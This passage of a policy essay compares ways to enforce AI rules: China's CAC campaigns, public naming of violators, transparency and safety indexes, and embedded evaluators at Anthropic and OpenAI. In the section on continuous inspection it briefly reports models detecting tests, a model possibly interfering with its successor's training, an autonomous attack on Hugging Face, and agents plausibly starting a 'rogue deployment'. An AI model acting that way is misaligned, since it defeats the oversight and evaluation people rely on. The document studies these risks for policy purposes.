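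This was much gentler than the shutdowns in Linyi, where authorities closed compliant and polluting factories alike. When officials found sexual or otherwise harmful material in agents on several AI platforms, the CAC reserved warnings, fines, removal and closure for those that refused to correct it. That should keep the risk of punishing compliant companies low, although a regulator is unlikely to report its mistakes in a summary of its own successes.

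Chinese authorities also enforced the rules between the two yearly campaigns. In February 2026, they announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a separate drive against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Because filing, patrols and smaller drives were also under way, we can't tell from China's results what a campaign would achieve alone.

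### Eighteen engineers under a five-day deadline

The best account from inside the companies comes from a study of earlier campaigns on mobile app privacy. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched these campaigns with the CAC and two other agencies in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023. By June 2022, the ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and at least 3,000 had disappeared from app stores as a result.

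*Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people who had worked on these reviews, including developers, testers and security engineers. The researchers recruited most of the interviewees in autumn 2023 through WeChat groups about app privacy. The interviewees worked in ten cities, for companies with 20 to 200,000 employees. Each interview lasted 50 to 70 minutes, and the researchers stopped recruiting when interviews no longer produced new themes.

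According to the engineers, government agencies picked a set of apps every month or two, usually popular ones. If an app failed, the agencies named it in a public bulletin, and its company typically had five business days to fix it. The agencies then checked the new version and told app stores to remove the app if the problem remained. App stores also had to review every new app before publishing it.

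Five days was often too short. An engineer might have to ask the legal team whether the finding was correct, ask the security team to reproduce it, and then persuade an outside supplier to change its code. One interviewee's app needed an outside code package only to show maps, but the package also included a voice-recording feature that the engineer could not remove. Companies threatened to cut engineers' pay over violations, even when the business model or the app's design caused them. Engineers worked overtime to meet the deadline.

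The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Eight interviewees had received conflicting reports on the same app from different stores, some of which outsourced their reviews. One app collected extra data only on the Huawei model the store had tested it on, so its developers could not find the violation on their own phones. Standards also changed quickly. One engineer recalled that Bluetooth information came to count as personal data within a month.

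Still, some companies went beyond quick repairs and made changes that are hard to undo between campaigns. Six interviewees described involving several departments in privacy throughout an app's development. Seven said their companies provided training, in some cases by government officials. Others had a security team or an outside firm test each app before submission. Engineers from rival companies also shared solutions in online groups.

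Six interviewees felt there were fewer intrusive apps than before. Before the campaigns, one of them had worked on a flashlight app that read users' calendars and signed them up for charges they had not authorised. Engineers who had resisted privacy work as a distraction came to accept it. Suppliers of third-party code began to fix their products once the agencies reported violations to them directly.

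Other companies found ways around the reviews. One engineer said that large companies commonly control some of an app's features from their own servers, so they can turn off the intrusive ones while the store reviews the app and turn them on again after approval. These companies match the one in the earlier arithmetic that can switch compliance on and off, and they can do it at almost no cost. Some companies also kept collecting unnecessary data and added a plausible justification to their privacy policies, which stores generally accepted.

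Jing and colleagues point out that engineers may not know how stores carry out reviews. The sample is also biased, probably in the campaigns' favour, since people who join a discussion group on privacy compliance are likely to take it more seriously than most. The engineers couldn't say whether good habits last after a campaign ends, because this one was still running and its fourth round had begun only months before the interviews. Some of the improvement could also be due to the new privacy law China passed in 2021.

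The stores' software easily caught apps that collected a phone's identification numbers, because it could watch a fixed set of system functions. It almost never caught apps that misused a person's identity number or family information, which one engineer considered far more sensitive. This may be the most worrying detail for AI, because an AI inspector could similarly become very good at finding missing labels while learning little about what a model can do.

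### Swings from lax to harsh

In *High Wire* (2024), the law professor Angela Zhang explains why Chinese technology companies face bursts of enforcement. In her account, agencies take their cues from the top leadership. While the leaders favour growth, agencies leave the companies alone and problems build up. When the leaders turn against the companies, agencies compete to look tough and go too far, and the leaders eventually relax again because of the damage to business. Her main example is the crackdown that began in late 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group.

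Zhang thinks AI developers have been in the lax part of this cycle. In a separate article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the country's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry. She warns that this leniency could let dangers grow until they cause an accident.

Recent signals from China's leadership fit that reading. On 30 July 2026, in the middle of the campaign, the Politburo called for both wider use of AI across the economy and better governance of it, according to Merits & Tree. The filing figures kept rising and show no sign that the campaign deterred developers from launching products.

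The campaigns have been less volatile than Zhang's theory might suggest. Both started on 30 April, and the CAC announced the length of the 2026 campaign on the first day, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). That looks more like a regularised campaign, one that recurs on a known cycle until it becomes an institution, than a sudden swing. But two years are too few to establish a cycle, and Zhang's theory is about what happens when leaders change their minds. A serious accident involving a Chinese model would test it much better than two campaigns launched in calm periods.

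### Relapse or a moving target

The rise from 3,500 products in the first phase of 2025 to 14,000 in the first phase of 2026 does not show whether compliance rose or fell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials checked 35,000 products in 2025 and found violations in 10 percent, or 3,500. If they checked 280,000 in 2026 and found violations in 5 percent, the count would rise to 14,000 even though the violation rate had halved. The CAC's statements on the two phases of 2026 don't include the number of checks, and there is no comparison group of provinces or products outside the campaign.

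A campaign repeated every year is equally hard to interpret. Companies may have stopped complying after the 2025 inspections ended, or the rules and the industry may have changed. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025, between the two campaigns, and the 2026 campaign also targeted data poisoning. But both campaigns targeted products that had not been filed, and filing has been required since 2023. The CAC could largely settle which explanation is right by publishing how many of the unfiled products it caught in 2026 were already running during the 2025 campaign. Old products would suggest that the first campaign missed them or failed to change them, while new ones would suggest that each year brings developers that have not been inspected before.

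Neither campaign provides much evidence about catastrophic risk. In September 2026 the CAC described seven groups of typical cases. Six concerned social media accounts that had, for example, faked disaster scenes, impersonated celebrities or used AI to rewrite classic novels. Only one concerned AI products, and the offence was sexual content and other material harmful to minors.

The first phase dealt more directly with developers, since it covered their security reviews and training data. But the measure in the CAC's July statement most relevant to catastrophic risk is MiniMax's blocking of viruses and phishing software. The statement reports no tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or evade human control. Officials also took down nine datasets, which could have been important because a poisoned dataset can affect every model trained on it, but the CAC did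 not say what was wrong with them.

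## The case for naming violators in public

A fine costs a company money. If the regulator also publishes the company's name, customers may leave, investors may sell, employees may complain or quit, and legislators may demand tougher rules. Other companies also learn that the regulator is checking. Publishing a name costs the regulator almost nothing, so defenders of shaming lists (official or private publications naming firms that broke rules or scored badly) see them as a way to get more deterrence from a few inspections.

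### What publicity adds to a fine

Let *R* be what a firm loses from bad publicity when the regulator catches it. The firm then complies when

*p* × (*F* + *R*) ≥ *c*

In the earlier example, a developer that paid $200,000 a month to comply and risked a $1 million fine broke the rules when its monthly chance of a penalty was 0.1. It would comply if bad publicity cost it at least another $1 million, which a large developer could lose if a few business customers left. But publicity still depends on someone detecting the violation, and if the chance of a penalty is only 0.01, the publicity would have to cost the developer at least $19 million.

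Publicity can also change the behaviour of firms that have not been named, by raising their estimate of *p* or showing them how large *R* can be. In a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) distinguished this general deterrence from specific deterrence, the effect on the named firm.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on general deterrence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2009, it began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken safety rules. The policy required a release for any fine of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's "Regulation by Shaming".

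Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A facility fined $39,000 has probably committed much the same violations as one fined $41,000, but the policy required a press release only about the second. If other workplaces improve more after fines just above the cutoff than after fines just below it, publicity is the likely reason. The data covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*.

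After OSHA issued a press release naming a violator, other facilities complied substantially better and their workers had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single release did. JLC's *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance* reports that nearby facilities improved more than if OSHA had inspected each of them directly. The fall in injuries suggests that employers did more than improve their paperwork.

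The number 210 depends on how many other firms hear about the violation. If a story about one of five frontier developers improved compliance at each of the other four as much as a direct inspection would, it would replace four inspections. The thousands of companies that make AI apps are more like the workplaces OSHA regulates.

Johnson also found evidence that employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their workers. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, though Johnson thought social media might partly replace the newspapers.

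### Two lists of polluters

In July 1990, British Columbia's environment ministry began publishing a twice-yearly list of plants that broke pollution rules or otherwise worried it. Because the ministry also kept taking violators to court, Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante (2002), in *Incentives for Pollution Control*, could compare the list with ordinary penalties in the same programme. They found that the list did more to reduce emissions and improve compliance than orders, fines and penalties did. The list worked alongside stricter standards, which also had a large effect. The comparison is less reliable than Johnson's because plants got onto the list by polluting, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway.

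The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a monthly Clean Air Act watch list for internal use until late 2011, when its existence and the names on some of the lists became public. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) estimates that the average probability of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points when a facility first went on the list, and by 15 to 23 points when the list became public.

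So facilities improved even while the list was secret, presumably because officials paid them more attention. Publicity may also have worked partly by influencing officials. US states do most Clean Air Act enforcement, and the EPA rarely uses its formal powers against lax states. *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement* (Evans and Stafford, 2019) examined whether the list, since abandoned, gave the EPA an informal way to influence them. A public list of AI violators could similarly embarrass a regulator that had failed to act against a well-known one.

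### Who would punish an AI developer

Business customers have good reason to care about a developer's record, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) offers this as one explanation for why the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on transparency as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Consumers are less able to use technical disclosures. Neither businesses nor consumers have much reason to leave a developer over a danger that falls mostly on other people, such as a model that helps someone else build a weapon.

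*Can Capital Markets Create Incentives for Pollution Control?* reviews American and Canadian evidence that investors react to published pollution data. This pressure should be weaker on AI developers without publicly traded shares. It should hardly affect DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund. A developer becomes more exposed to it when preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI has been doing since its 2025 restructuring.

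Johnson's finding about workers suggests that employees could be the strongest influence on frontier developers. These companies compete for a small number of specialists, who can easily find another job. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a single week in February 2026. But staff often know about a problem before any regulator does, so an official announcement may tell them little. If the most worried employees leave, the company may also face less internal opposition.

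The details in an announcement may be the part most useful to rival developers. Five companies that watch one another closely would know that inspectors exist with or without an announcement, but they need examples of what a phrase like "safe and secure" requires, and a published violation gives them one.

Legislators have already responded to naming. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first edition of the transparency index for the EU AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. But companies and their investors can push back. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million, partly from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 the fund was struggling, pro-safety groups had become a major source of campaign money, and eight state attorneys general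 had sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors. In that climate, bad publicity could hurt a developer more by leading to new laws than by driving away customers.

### Official names in China

China's industry ministry and its local counterparts publish lists of apps that violate users' rights. Jiangsu province's communications authority issued its first list of 2026 in February, according to Merits & Tree. Few users are likely to read these lists, and a named company has more to fear from being removed from app stores than from embarrassment. We can therefore learn little about the effect of naming alone from the results of the ministry's app-privacy campaigns.

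The CAC also publishes "typical cases", examples it selects to show what it punishes. It released a batch on unlabelled AI content on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. Li (2026) reported in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* that this was the first major enforcement action the authorities had disclosed since labelling became compulsory.

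The next day, the social media platform RedNote announced that it would get better at detecting AI-generated content, add missing labels itself and limit the spread of unlabelled posts, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). The timing fits general deterrence, but RedNote is very unlikely to have planned the change overnight, and the labelling rules had already been in force for five months.

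On 28 April, two days before its yearly campaign began, the CAC named three AI products that had failed to label content properly: the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Cat Box and the image generator Jimeng (GMT8 Press, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms*, 2026). ByteDance makes all three. Regulators questioned the platforms, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). That article mentions no fine, so publicity may have been a large part of the punishment. It also omits the products' names, which would have spared ByteDance some embarrassment abroad.

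China's market regulator published five typical cases of unfair competition involving AI that same February, to guide other businesses, according to National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026). One company, which had supplied AI calling software to loan intermediaries, was fined only 200,000 yuan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 200'000 fine against Shanghai Qiaopin*. A fine that small would barely affect a frontier developer, though the public announcement might.

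With OSHA's $40,000 cutoff for press releases, employers knew roughly which violations would make the news. Officials pick typical cases at their own discretion, so companies learn what the officials dislike, but they can't tell how many other violators escaped or whether politics protected them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outside China, universities and advocacy groups have done much of the naming. Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It gives companies one point for each of 100 types of information they disclose, such as the computing power used to train their main model. The average score rose sharply in the second edition and fell in the third.

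| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies that prepared their own reports | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators kept unchanged from the previous edition | – | 100 | 9 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the latest average score is still 4 points above the first. Stanford does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

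The rise in scores in 2024 partly reflected real improvement. The researchers asked companies to write their own reports for the first time, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed how much computing power they had used. Other points were easier to earn, such as by clarifying that no human labour was used to create training data. The researchers also corresponded with companies for months for the second edition, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to fear of a bad score.

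Most of the fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The overall average fell by 17 points. Wan and colleagues give the score changes for eight of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and these changes average about −6 points. They say that the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly. Newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, account for much of the difference.

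The criteria also became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now it must list those it specifically trained the model to have. But some companies also became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

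The six companies in all three editions gained about 7 points on average between 2023 and 2025, despite the stricter criteria. AI21 Labs rose by 41 points and Amazon by 27 after poor first scores, while Meta and OpenAI, the early leaders of the six, lost 23 and 13. This could be because shame pulls up the worst performers but gives the best no reason to stay ahead. It could also be chance, since extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle.

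Wan and colleagues similarly found that the five large members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Companies earn some of their points through effort spent on the index itself. They gained an average of almost 10 points after seeing their provisional scores and corresponding with the researchers. IBM copied the format of the examples supplied with the questions in nearly all its answers. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers had to assess by searching public documents.

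The gap between companies that wrote reports and those that didn't was smaller on six indicators that anyone can check, such as public terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others 3.5. The index also led some companies to disclose how they protect their models from theft, which an earlier promise had not done. Of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration, 11 had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because the researchers had asked.

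### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades companies on safety more broadly. When it published the first edition of these grades in 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody" (*“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). The July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), openly aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

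Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that companies could choose to answer.

| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
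| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower overall grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says this suggests that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

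These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that private grades can hold companies to their promises, but they don't prove that the index had no effect. The companies might have retreated further without it. The experts could also have become stricter, because a company whose models grow more dangerous needs better safeguards to deserve the same grade. The institute also obtained new information when five leading companies answered its survey for the first time in late 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

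### Tracking specific promises

A tracker that checks a particular promise avoids some of this ambiguity. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for evaluating dangerous models against "red lines". The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group, found the following February that most had not fully kept the promise. It singled out Mistral, Meta and xAI, among others.

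Naming violators did not quickly fix the problem. Later in 2025, Wan and colleagues found that neither Mistral nor xAI had disclosed thresholds at which a risk would become unacceptable. Their criterion differed from the Seoul promise but covered a central part of it.

Even a precise promise can produce minimal compliance. An anonymous website, *OpenAI Report Card*, grades OpenAI against its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement required the company's controlling foundation to add one director who was not also on the board of the for-profit company. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. According to the site, this met the minimum requirement but missed its intent, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Still, when a promise includes a number and a date, nobody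 can dispute whether the company kept it.

### Scores that reward disclosure

IBM scored 95 on the 2025 transparency index, about twice Anthropic's score, but the gap is little evidence of which company is safer. The IBM model behind that score cost an estimated $10 million to build, so it almost certainly poses less catastrophic risk than the most capable models, and IBM gives away fewer valuable secrets by describing it.

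Researchers who build transparency indexes can reply that they never promised to measure safety, and that outsiders can't judge a safeguard they don't know about. The Safety Index tries to go further, but it still relies heavily on what companies publish, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safe individual models are in use. All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. Evaluators with inside access can check claims that people compiling a public scorecard cannot.

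A scorecard can at least grade companies on whether they disclose information they would rather keep private. In the 2025 transparency index, 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which help with sales. Only four published risk test results when they released the model. A ranking based on total points gives both kinds of disclosure equal credit, so a company can make up for missing risk results with easier disclosures.

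### Fading shame and growing secrecy

Shame may also wear off. Six of the nine companies in the latest Safety Index got a D+ or worse, and a bad grade is less embarrassing when most of the industry has one. The number of companies preparing reports for the transparency index fell from 14 to 7 in a year. British Columbia's list and OSHA's press releases had an advantage because they named particular violators while most other firms stayed out of the news. A scorecard could do the same by announcing only changes, such as a company dropping a pledge.

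Public scores can give companies a reason to refuse cooperation. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and several others declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index, and the researchers did not score them. Anthropic also declined to write a report, but the researchers scored it from public information. If companies can avoid being ranked by refusing, those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. Still, naming is probably not the main cause of the secrecy. Google cited trade secrets and security as reasons for withholding information, and Wan and colleagues also blame copyright lawsuits over training data.

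The danger is greater when a regulator relies on companies to report their own violations, as California mostly does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad publicity costs a developer $5 million, the fine for concealing an incident is $1 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed incident. If the regulator names every developer that has an incident, reporting one costs $5 million and hiding it costs an average of $600,000 (10% of $6 million), so the developer keeps quiet. If the regulator names only developers that hide incidents, hiding one still costs an average of $600,000 but reporting it brings no bad publicity, so the developer has a reason to report.

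## The case for continuous inspection

One way to stop developers from hiding incidents is to keep those who report them out of the news. Another is to have an inspector close enough to notice the incidents. In the last example, hiding an incident cost the developer much less than the $5 million in bad publicity from reporting it. If an inspector discovered 90% of hidden incidents instead of 10%, hiding one would cost an average of $5.4 million, so the developer would do better to report it.

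Continuous inspection, meaning constant or routinely repeated checks, is the most direct way to raise that percentage. Its defenders also expect it to find faults before they do harm. An inspector who keeps coming back learns how a firm works and can advise it if it wants to comply but doesn't know how.

### Faults that arise before release

Until recently, outsiders often tested a new AI model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that can be too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a badly behaved model could do damage during that period, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which nobody can check by testing the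 model alone. Some models also detect that they are being tested.

Apollo, a safety lab that tests models for deception, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that the fault arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also supports the argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and explained how they monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such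 a deployment very hard to shut down. Tests of the companies' released products alone could hardly have supported either conclusion.

Inspectors also learn by talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said about interviewing employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

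Outside evaluators can also advise the developer. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Giving advice creates a difficulty, because an inspector who helped design a safeguard will later have to judge it.

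### More inspections in California and Gujarat

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or went out of business more often.

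This is strong evidence, because workplaces were chosen at random for a visit and the researchers measured injuries instead of paperwork. But the study compares a single visit with no visit, so we can't tell from it what repeated visits or a permanent inspector would add. The inspectors also knew what a dangerous workplace looked like, while inspectors of AI developers often lack comparable knowledge.

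An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to testing whether more inspection is better. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group from a sample of 960 industrial plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution hardly changed.

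One reason is that the regulator kept its costly penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violators, while most of the extra visits went to plants with less extreme violations. Suppose an inspector finds a developer's violation in 30% of months and the regulator penalises one in twenty of those violations. The monthly chance of a penalty is then 1.5%, and finding violations twice as often raises it to only 3%. With a $1 million fine, the expected monthly penalty rises from $15,000 to $30,000, so a developer that would have to spend $200,000 a month on compliance still breaks the rules.

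The other reason is that the regulator was already good at choosing its targets. When officials decided which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the experiment's main result.

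With five frontier developers, a regulator has little need to choose which firms to visit. But an inspector inside one of them still has to choose which of hundreds of training runs, safeguards and internal tools to examine, and the Gujarat result suggests letting inspectors follow their suspicions. It also suggests that a permanent inspector who can't trigger a penalty may achieve little.

### When a bank regulator moved to Dallas

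Factory injuries and smoke happen every day, whereas AI regulators mostly want to prevent rare disasters. Bank failures are a closer comparison. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines an accidental cut in supervision. In 1983, a regional office that supervised American savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff chose not to move, and the number of examinations fell.

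The rules stayed the same, but lenders in that region took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere, and more of them failed. The loss of supervisors is the most likely explanation, since the office's move was not a response to anything a particular lender had done. The study can't separate the effect of the number of examinations from the effect of losing experienced people who knew the lenders, but a defender of continuous inspection would expect both to matter.

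### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

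Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company uses them. Anthropic wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

METR published two sets of findings in the weeks after the announcement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public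 version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed to do this review before it got the new access, and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. So METR learned a good deal that didn't require working inside Anthropic. A law requiring developers to send their full risk reports to a regulator might have revealed the same weakness.

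The second set, on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the unpublished version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

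METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It attributed the decision to what it expected from future models, so we can't be sure that METR's findings prompted it.

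Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, a much broader power than redacting only the preset categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

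### Narrower access at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. The company announced something more limited on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
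|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Find out whether models try to undermine safeguards | Review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception |
| Access | Similar to internal risk staff | Agreed models, data and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can remove | Preset categories of information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

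The Apollo column draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The Transluce column comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Apollo argues that some of the worst problems arise before release, so this restriction keeps from the public the results that embedding was supposed to provide. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them.

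Conversations with staff also come with conditions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, NPR reported. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

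METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will have the most freedom in how it investigates that run, because it will set its own priorities and follow up what it finds, much as officials in Gujarat followed their suspicions. But OpenAI and METR agreed on the run beforehand, so METR can't follow a suspicion into another run.

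### Inspectors by invitation and inspectors by law

Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to bank examiners is accurate about where they work but misleading about their authority. A bank can't remove its government examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access there. Any of the four companies in METR's spring pilot could have withdrawn, without anyone outside knowing, at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information.

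When companies can refuse inspection, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to take part, as with transparency scores. The freedom to refuse also limits the consequences of a bad finding. METR can publish its opinion and embarrass Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop a release. In Gujarat, doubling the inspections achieved little even though the regulator could close a plant.

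Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 that large frontier developers can't refuse, whereas METR needs an invitation. But the audits will be narrower than METR's assessments, because auditors will mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, not how dangerous its models are. A fault could also appear and do its damage between audits.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators permanently inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Only one Republican has backed it so far. Even if Congress passed it this month, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, until the middle of 2028.

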